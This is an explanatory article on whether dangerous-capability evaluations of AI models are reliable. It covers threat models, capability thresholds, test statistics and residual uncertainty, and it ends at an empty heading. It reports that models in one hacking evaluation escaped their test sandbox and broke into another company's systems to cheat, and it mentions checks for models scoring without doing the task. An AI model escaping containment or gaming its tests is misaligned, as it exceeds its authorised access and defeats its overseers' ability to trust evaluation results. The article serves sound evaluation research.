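# Reliability of dangerous-capability evaluations for general-purpose AI models

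## What dangerous-capability evaluations test and what they decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test or study of whether a general-purpose AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large neural networks that developers train on huge collections of text and code, and people use them for anything from homework to software engineering. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and often during development. Government institutes and independent research groups also run evaluations. The results help a company decide how tightly to guard a model and whom to let use it.

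Developers have to test a general-purpose model to find out what it can do, because its abilities emerge from training and nobody writes them in one by one. Users can later raise those abilities in ways that are hard to foresee, by wording requests well, training the model further or connecting it to software tools, as the British government's AI Security Institute explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Evaluators try to discover what the model can do before users do. They call getting a model to show its full ability elicitation, and they do not expect to finish it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, treats whatever testers draw out of a model on one occasion as a lower bound on what it can do.

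Most of the effort goes into a short list of hazards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated hacking, and automated AI research. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It puts nuclear weapons on a secondary list, partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. It includes AI self-improvement because a sharp acceleration in AI research could produce new dangerous abilities faster than a company's oversight can find them.

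### Threat models

An evaluator starts from a threat model, a detailed account of how a particular kind of actor could cause a particular harm and what stands in the way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the actor's resources (money, training, equipment, materials and accomplices) to a ladder, and the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor to a gate. A state laboratory starts near the top of the ladder and a lone amateur near the bottom. A model adds some rungs but not others; for example, it can help someone plan an experiment but cannot supply the virus. The same model may therefore matter a great deal to a trained microbiologist and hardly at all to a novice, or the other way round, depending on which rungs each of them lacks.

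Hacking and biology call for different tests. A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so a model can attempt a complete attack inside a test network. Making a biological weapon requires materials and practical skill, and no responsible tester will have anyone make one. Evaluators instead use a proxy task, a safe or simple task that stands in for the harmful one, and then have to argue that success on the proxy is evidence about the harmful task.

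The Frontier Model Forum considers a comparison with an older model usually enough if the new model does worse across the board and the developer already considered the older one safe to release. For stronger models, testers look for bottlenecks, which are skills that specialists think an attacker would need and could not easily get. They then check whether the model supplies those skills. The most demanding approach simulates a long stretch of the threat scenario with and without the model, so it depends less on the experts having guessed the right bottleneck.

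### The main kinds of evidence

Question sets are the quickest evaluations to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, with some of the information given in pictures. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to its *System Card* (2026), the test report that Anthropic publishes with each Claude release. Other question sets require open-ended answers, which a second language model marks using a rubric that specialists wrote. A high score is good evidence of knowledge but much weaker evidence that an amateur could use that knowledge, and the AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

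In agent tasks, testers give the model something to do and software, called scaffolding, that lets it use tools, see the results and try again. A common form for hacking is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. A computer can score the exercise by checking whether the model found the flag. Scores can change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

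Expert red teaming is less structured. Specialists work through a dangerous scenario with the model, follow up on whatever looks promising, and judge how much it helped. Anthropic has them rate that help on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, and no expert has yet given a Claude model a 4. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. With so few raters, the result can depend heavily on which experts take part.

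Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they already had, so they need a comparison group. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic gave ten PhD chemists a planning exercise about a novel chemical agent. Seven had the model and three had only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 calls the uplift "significant", but three people make a very small comparison group, and the exercise didn't test whether participants could make the chemical. According to CSIS, researchers in a much larger laboratory trial, with 153 participants, found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

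The AI Security Institute sorts its evaluations into tiers that take progressively longer. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. A round that adds hand-tuned elicitation and some expert probing takes one to two weeks of testing. Full red teaming and human trials can take several weeks, and the institute reserves them for models that show a big jump in ability or something worrying in the quicker rounds. This approach works only if the quicker tests catch what the slower ones would have caught, and the institute lists whether they do as an open question.

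Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, while outside groups wrote some of the tests, graded others, or ran their own. METR, an independent evaluator, ran its own tests on automated AI research. Government testers have no product to sell and can draw on what their governments know about real adversaries. Even so, the AI Security Institute said in an early account that it thought the science was too young for outside evaluators to certify any system as safe.

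### Capability thresholds: CB-1, CB-2, High and Critical

Developers tie evaluation results to action by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say in advance they will require stronger protections. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model meets CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level for biology is similar, but OpenAI measures a model's uplift against the tools available in 2021, so later improvements in search engines or rival models do not reduce it.

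CB-2 concerns new weapons and better-equipped people. A model meets it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits such work, so that a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was close to this threshold. In a harmless exercise on protecting rice from an engineered crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists working with the model outperformed all three teams that included a plant specialist. When Anthropic set the same problem for Mythos 5.1, with five teams, the specialists did slightly better. Both times, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment, but still restricted access to advanced biology. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026),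 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it.

OpenAI's levels for hacking work similarly. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

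The distinction first mattered in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, after more testing, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra does meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

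Developers change their thresholds over time. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its framework that month. A claim that a model is "below the threshold" is therefore hard to interpret without a date.

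### One evaluation from start to finish

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of Mythos 5.1 against CB-1 that shows how the parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation relate to each other and where errors could occur.

The threat model was a person or small group with basic scientific training who wants to produce a known weapon. Anthropic looked at help across the whole process, which is long and has many points of failure, rather than at single alarming answers. The threat model is the first possible source of error, since the real danger might come from a different kind of actor or by a route that nobody wrote down.

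Alongside its red teaming, Anthropic used three automated evaluations: the virology questions, two long design tasks on acquiring a pathogen, and a task on getting past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. All are proxies, so they may not accurately measure the capability of concern. Anthropic has come to doubt the screening task in particular, because its automatic marking can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not function biologically. The company plans to retire that task.

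Testers then had to get the model to attempt the tasks. The finished model tends to refuse such requests, so Anthropic took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the training that produces refusals. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed. When testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, the score understates what the model can do.

On the virology questions, the model scored 0.58, far above the experts' 0.221, which Anthropic had chosen as the threshold for notable capability. On the two design tasks, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, against a threshold of 0.80. On the screening task, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, while even the "low concern" threshold required all ten. Scoring also introduces errors. Mythos 5 had scored 0.77 on the first design task, and Anthropic traced the shortfall to shorter answers that skipped small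 steps for which the rubric gave points. An update to the software behind the virology test reversed the order of two other models. Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, but after the update it trailed by 0.55 to 0.59. Shifts of that size hardly matter when the threshold is 0.221, but they could matter a good deal for a model right at a threshold.

Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say "with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and it treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed, as it had with less capable predecessors. People reached this verdict by weighing mixed results, not by applying a formula, and their judgment could be wrong.

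The verdict led to safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse or harm. For CB-1 these include filters that check conversations in real time, controls on who can get an exemption, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) against theft. Safeguards can also block harmless questions, because much biology is "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched an earlier model with almost all biology queries blocked, including ordinary ones. Safeguards can also fail, so harm may still occur even when the verdict is correct.

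### Capability, inclination and risk

Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to elicit it. Inclination, which the technical literature calls propensity, is what the model tends to do unprompted or when a user asks. The two can easily differ. A model that often disobeys instructions may be too weak to do much damage. If a model reliably follows instructions, it may help a malicious user do something terrible.

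A single incident can show both a model's capability and its inclination. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its hacking evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in required capability, but it also showed an inclination to act without being asked, which a perfect score on a capture-the-flag exercise would not have revealed.

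Risk is how likely severe harm is, and how bad it would be, given a model's users, its safeguards and the state of the world. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces the latest pair. Fable goes to everyone, with strong filters for biology and hacking, while Mythos goes to vetted organisations, with looser filters. The two versions have the same capabilities but pose different risks. Anthropic can therefore treat Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons and still judge the catastrophic risk from that source "low, but still not negligible".

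A capability finding has one advantage over the others. If a model really cannot help with a weapon, neither its inclinations nor its users' intentions matter for that hazard, and the developer doesn't need filters for it. If the model can help, the developer must also show that the safeguards work against people trying to defeat them.

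## What it means for an evaluation to be reliable

A company needs a reliable evaluation before it leaves out a safeguard because its model lacks some capability, but "reliable" can mean several things. One is repeatability, which means that the test gives the same result when someone runs it again. Another is construct validity, which means that the test measures the ability its designers care about. A third is external validity, which means that the result carries over from the test to real conditions. A fourth concerns error rates, or how often the final verdict is wrong in each direction. A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too light is repeatable but inaccurate.

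In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading AI evaluations as a biochemist reads a laboratory paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that measurement supports. For example, a standard protein test might show that treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones. The treatment might be suppressing production of the protein, but the cells might also be breaking it down faster, so even an accurate measurement of the amount doesn't establish that production fell.

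### Repeatability

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators deal with this by running each task several times. METR does so for its "time horizon", one of the best-known measurements of what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and hacking, which gives most tasks a length in human working time. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length *t*, which can be written as:

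P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *b* sets how steeply. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated many models' time horizons with more tasks and new testing software. The new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which is a good result for repeatability. But in March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026) independently reanalyzed the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, and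 including failed human attempts as well raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the absolute figure for any one model. This complicates the use of capability thresholds, which are absolute levels.

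Repeatability is the easiest property to check, but it is the weakest evidence that an evaluation is reliable. The automatic marking in Anthropic's DNA-screening task, for example, can reject workable approaches, so the task could give the same wrong score on every run.

### Construct validity

Batalis points out that a multiple-choice score and unaided recall are different kinds of evidence, since most people find it easier to pick the capital of Laos from a list of four cities than to name it unprompted. A model's high score on the Virology Capabilities Test shows that it can choose correct answers more often than experts do, but not that it would bring up the same facts for a user who doesn't know what to ask. Similarly, some evaluations plant errors in published laboratory protocols and ask the model to find them. Success at this task is not direct evidence that the model can help someone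 whose experiment has failed, because the cause may not be in the written protocol.

Interpreting a proxy task requires different assumptions depending on whether the model fails or succeeds. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if nobody can do the harmful task without being able to do the proxy. Otherwise, a model may fail the proxy and still be dangerous. Success is alarming only if the ability to do the proxy is nearly sufficient for the harm. For example, a novice who relies on the model for all of the theory needs the model to know it, so a low score on a written virology test is reassuring about that novice. A high score is much less informative, because the novice still lacks practical skill. A low score provides very little reassurance about a trained virologist, who already knows the theory, so a test that is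 valid for one threat model can be nearly useless for another.

Construct validity also affects the scale on which evaluators report results. METR assumes that each tenfold increase in the time people need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, but the assumption held fairly well outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

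### External validity and the evaluation gap

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which a model's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice.

Several comparisons from late 2026 show the gap in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives figures on the use of agents by OpenAI's researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents finished 46% of multi-hour research tasks without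 help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such company data to calculate the length of real task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of that difference may come from the extrapolation, since Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR's units instead of using METR's own measurements. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, ratios this large would be hard to explain without some real difference between tidy test tasks and everyday work.

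Treating this gap as a safety margin would be a mistake, because an attacker does not need the dependable work an employer wants. An attacker can discard nine bad results and use the tenth, and a human accomplice can supply whatever the model lacks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that models may perform much better in real use than in tests, because people can find approaches that no evaluator tried.

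The gap is widest where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models in November to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal quotes METR's Matt Putz, who called such judgement-heavy tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". This matters for verdicts about novel weapons. Anthropic cited weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement when it concluded that its Mythos models fell short of CB-2, and these are among the abilities that evaluators are worst at measuring.

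### What a success shows and what a failure shows

When a model breaks into a test network, Barnett and Thiergart treat the result as conclusive evidence that it can do at least that much. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and computing time it was given. Better elicitation might change the outcome, and no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited a model's full ability. Their results can therefore establish a lower bound on that ability but not an upper bound, however many failures they record.

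For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept a more modest standard, under which evaluators need to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, rather than everything it could ever do. A company can give its testers a helpful-only model and let them train it further on dangerous tasks. If the testers still can't get the model to do those tasks, an amateur with ordinary access will probably do no better. This argument is weaker for a government with its own specialists, and it fails if someone steals the model's weights, since the thief then has the same advantages as the testers. An evaluation can therefore rule out a capability only for particular people with particular access. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluations were still very likely to miss important capabilities, even by this more modest standard.

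Successes can be misleading too. A model may have seen the answers in training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new version may also have been harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memorization. But the original 100% was clearly poor evidence about Astra's ability to attack unfamiliar software. Models can also score points without doing the task, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. METR checks for such cheating by using keyword searches and other language models to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

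Evaluation results also depend partly on luck. If a model succeeds once in 60 attempts, its true success rate could be below 0.1%. Whether such a low rate matters depends on how hard it is to try again and whether the user can recognise a success. In hacking, a program can often make thousands of attempts and immediately detect which one worked. Laboratory attempts can take weeks, and a novice may not be able to tell a good result from a bad one.

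Finally, a success may be real but narrow. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably answer about 60% of similar questions from the same source. Real targets do not come from a standard set, so the score may not predict how the model would perform against them.

### Zero successes in 60 attempts

Statistics can say how much a run of failures proves, provided that the attempts are independent and resemble the real thing. Let *q* be the model's true chance of success on each attempt. The chance of 60 failures in a row is then (1 − q)^60. For a 95% upper bound, one looks for the value of *q* at which so long a run of failures would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

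(1 − q)^60 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A handy approximation is three divided by the number of attempts, which here gives 5%.

If the true success rate is at the 4.9% ceiling, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 chance, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. The true chance may be zero, but 60 failures are not enough to rule out 63%. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 20 attempts is below 5%, testers would need about 1,170 failures in a row. In general, they need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make.

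The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model always fails a task, repeating it after the first failure adds no evidence. Suppose that the 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six tasks, and that the model always solves or always fails any given task. The testers then have only six independent results, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 39%.

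In-between cases have a rough correction, which statisticians use for surveys that sample people in clusters. If *m* is the number of tries per task and *r* the correlation between tries at the same task, the effective number of attempts is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten tries per task and a correlation of 0.5, 60 attempts are equivalent to about 11 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 24%. Different tasks can also be closely related, for instance when several require the same trick. METR's suite of about 230 tasks falls into about 80 families, so METR (2026) resamples whole families when it calculates its intervals. Corrections of this kind do not help when the set-up itself is flawed, for instance when it lacks a tool that would have made every task possible, because more attempts with the same set-up will not reveal the flaw.

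### False reassurance and false alarms

A developer finally has to decide whether a model is above or below a threshold, and that verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false reassurance clears a dangerous model, and a false alarm flags a safe one. How much a clean result should reassure depends on both error rates and on how likely the model was to be dangerous in the first place. Let *p* be that prior probability, *d* the share of dangerous models that the evaluation detects, and *c* the share of safe models that it clears. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a model is dangerous even though it passed:

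P(dangerous, given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c]

Suppose 20% of models like this one are dangerous, and the evaluation flags 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and the evaluation flags 160 of them and misses 40. Of the 800 safe models, it clears 720 and flags 80. So 40 of the 760 models that pass are dangerous (5.3%), as are 160 of the 240 that it flags (67%).

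The results change a good deal with the inputs. In this table the evaluation always clears 90% of safe models:

| Dangerous before the test | Dangerous models detected | Dangerous after a pass | Dangerous after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 80% | 5.3% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 50% | 80% | 18% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 83% |

As models improve, the prior probability that they have a dangerous capability rises, so a clean result on the same test gives less assurance with each generation. A second test would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. In the 20% example, passing a second such test would lower the probability from 5.3% to about 1.2%, but it would stay at 5.3% if the second test missed exactly the same models as the first.

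Nobody knows how often any real dangerous-capability evaluation misses a dangerous model or flags a safe one. To find out how often a medical test misses a disease, researchers run it on patients whose condition they have already established another way, such as by biopsy. Evaluators would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous or safe, and for biological weapons the only conclusive check would be to have someone make one. There are also few models to study, and both models and tests change every few months. The absence of a catastrophe after release is weak evidence that a model is safe, because safeguards or a lack of determined attackers could explain it equally well. Thresholds also contain phrases such as "significantly help", so two evaluators with the same facts could disagree about which models count as dangerous.

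An evaluation's detection rate may vary with how dangerous the AI system is. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which danger is a single scale and evaluators report the highest level that any test reveals. If the tests have a constant sensitivity *k* along the scale, and a system is a distance *x* past a threshold, then the chance that every test misses the crossing is e^(−kx). That chance is close to 100% for a system only just past the threshold, and it falls as the system moves further beyond. The evaluation is therefore least likely to catch a crossing just after it happens, which is when the developer most needs to know. Real tests don't line up on one scale, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to judge how sensitive they are in so young a field. The pattern should still hold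 widely, so an evaluation that detects 80% of grossly dangerous systems may detect a far smaller share of borderline ones.

### Saturation

Testers can rule out a capability only with a test that the model fails. A pass doesn't show how far the model's abilities extend beyond the test. Evaluators call a test saturated when leading models get nearly everything right, but it can stop being useful for ruling out capabilities much earlier. Mythos 5.1's score on the virology questions is far from perfect, but it is so far above the experts' average that testers can no longer use the questions to rule out a dangerous capability.

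As a task suite saturates, METR's time-horizon estimates become less precise at the upper end, which is the end that matters for ruling out a dangerous level of ability. In early 2026 the suite had no task longer than 30 hours and few that came close. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound is a little under half the estimate, which is METR's usual margin, but the upper bound is five and a half times the estimate. The model's successes were still enough to set the lower bound, but the suite had too few long tasks for it to fail, so the data could hardly distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

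The choice of curve also mattered more. Reasonable alternatives to METR's formula lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* had the same problem with a different set of tests, in which the model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra had saturated ten of the benchmarks, so the analysis added imaginary harder ones and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. The estimated horizon depends partly on these assumed failures. It was 43 minutes, with an interval from 10 minutes to 5.1 hours, when the analysis added three imaginary benchmarks at 4, 8 and 16 hours, and 1.1 hours when it added only one, at 1 hour.

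METR responded by adding harder tasks, and published new results on November 20, 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal reported that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But paying people to spend weeks on test tasks is expensive, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The new suite can therefore measure more capable models, but with less certainty about what its scale measures.

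When evaluators run out of tests, they can still argue for an upper bound from past trends. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to bound what OpenAI's models might be able to do six months later, based on experience with earlier systems and the steady growth of time horizons. Barnett and Thiergart reject this kind of forecast because a breakthrough could cause a sudden jump and dangerous abilities need not appear in a predictable order. So far the trend has been regular enough to count as evidence, but the upper bound is loose. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons more than triple in half a year even if nothing unexpected happens. The pace can also change. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March Cotra thought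 this forecast was much too conservative, and in November the estimate for the newest models was about a working week.

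## Lack of study and the uncertainty that remains after study

Suppose an evaluator puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 5%. If the evaluator has run no tests and took the figure from the record of similar models, a week of standard testing could change it a great deal. If the evaluator has tested the model for months, seen it pass everything, and kept the figure at 5% because tests of this kind might all miss the same thing, another week of the same tests would barely change it.

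Uncertainty about a model's dangerous capabilities can come from a lack of study, meaning that nobody has run the relevant tests or run them properly. Residual uncertainty is what remains after substantial study with the available methods. More testing should remedy a lack of study, but it may do very little to reduce residual uncertainty. For most models, some of the uncertainty is of each kind, and the 5% figure doesn't show how much.

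### The weight of evidence

In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence. The probability depends on the balance between the evidence for the claim and the evidence against it, while the weight is the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but Keynes thought that it always adds weight.

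Keynes gives the example of two urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for either urn, but much more evidence supports that figure for the first.

Later philosophers studied a related property, resilience, which Skyrms (1977) called resiliency in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*. A belief is resilient if new evidence would hardly change it. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *credal resilience* describes a coin that people already have good reason to think fair. If it lands heads four times in a row, they will still put the chance of heads on the next toss close to one half. But if they know nothing about the coin and at first consider every degree of bias equally likely, they should raise their estimate from one half to five sixths after the same four heads.

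The philosopher James Joyce later explained weight in terms of how a person's belief is spread over the possible chances of heads. Nearly all of the belief about the well-tested coin is concentrated around one half, while belief about the unknown coin is spread evenly from zero to one. A single probability is only the average of the spread, so it is the same for both coins.

Passing a test can lower the estimated risk of an untested AI model much more than that of a model that has already been tested many times. If an untested model has a 5% probability of being dangerous and passes a test that catches 70% of dangerous models, the probability falls to 1.6%. If the probability is still 5% after a model has passed twenty such tests, it will probably be about 5% after the twenty-first.

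However, an estimate's resilience depends on the kind of evidence added. An estimate that would barely change after a thousand more quiz questions might change completely after one laboratory trial with people. When an estimate stops changing, more tests of the same kind would add little, but the estimate may still be wrong.

Weight is also hard to measure. Keynes thought that people could compare the weights of two bodies of evidence only in special cases, such as when one includes all of the other and more. There is no obvious way to tell whether two thousand quiz questions weigh more than one small trial with people. Keynes was also unsure how much the idea mattered in practice.

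*Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* describes Jochen Runde's objection to the idea that new evidence always adds weight. Runde argues that new evidence can reveal that our evidence is more limited than we thought. Suppose testers discover after twenty runs that their software has been cutting off the model's answers halfway through. They know more than they did before, but they have much less basis for a verdict. Runde's objection seems right for AI evaluation, where testers often discover faults of this kind.

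### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Researchers who study technology and the environment classify gaps in knowledge differently. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, set out one such scheme in *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992) and restated it in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Under risk, people know the possible effects and their probabilities, while under uncertainty they know only the possible effects. Under ignorance, they don't know some of the important effects, so they don't know which questions to ask.

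Evaluators rarely face pure risk, where the possible harms and their probabilities are both known. They face uncertainty, in Wynne's sense, when they have a list of threat models but no good probabilities, and ignorance when the real danger is a route to harm that nobody has listed.

Another problem is ambiguity, which Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* describes as disagreement about how to sort and value the possibilities. Disputes over what counts as "significant" help are an example. More tests won't settle them, but a clearer threshold might.

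The ozone layer is Wynne's main example of ignorance. In the 1960s, regulators assessed and approved CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, without knowing that the gases would reach the stratosphere or how they would react there. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues reported a hole in the ozone layer, which they had found with instruments on the ground. NASA had satellites measuring ozone, but according to Wynne it had missed the hole because its software treated such large changes as false data. More satellite measurements would have gone through the same software.

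A blind spot is a flaw, like NASA's filter, that all tests of one kind share, so repeating them does not reveal it. Drawing on historical cases of environmental and health hazards, the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* advises regulators to look for blind spots in scientific knowledge and, separately, to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk.

A blind spot can make a calculation look much more precise than it is. Stirling compares the predicted safety of nuclear reactors with their record. Under the models that regulators used, a given reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After Chernobyl and three meltdowns at Fukushima, the record was worse than one release in 4,000 reactor-years, or at least 250 times the predicted rate. The comparison is slightly unfair because one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns,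 but counting them as one accident still leaves a ratio of about 125. Such calculations can miss events like the tsunami, which disabled several safety systems at once that might otherwise have failed separately.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the general point that a risk assessment gives the probability of harm only on the condition that its main argument is correct. The full probability has two parts:

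P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the probability of disaster would be one in 100. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the report's estimate.

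*Probing the Improbable* also considers the objection that this reasoning would prohibit everything, because nobody can completely disprove the risk of dropping a pencil. It replies that the reasoning would matter even to someone 90% convinced that safety reports should be taken at face value. In the example above, such a person should still double the report's estimate. A more direct answer is that dropping pencils, unlike a new AI model, has a long track record. People have done it countless times without disaster, so the probability of harm would be minute even if some theoretical argument about pencils turned out to be wrong.

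The philosopher Dominic Roser thinks the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, he argues that we almost always have some probability and should use the best one available, even if it is poorly supported. This is reasonable advice, and an evaluator can follow it by assigning a probability to blind spots too. But the overall probability doesn't determine whether the evaluator should run the same tests again, try a different method or stop testing.

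### A simple model of blind spots

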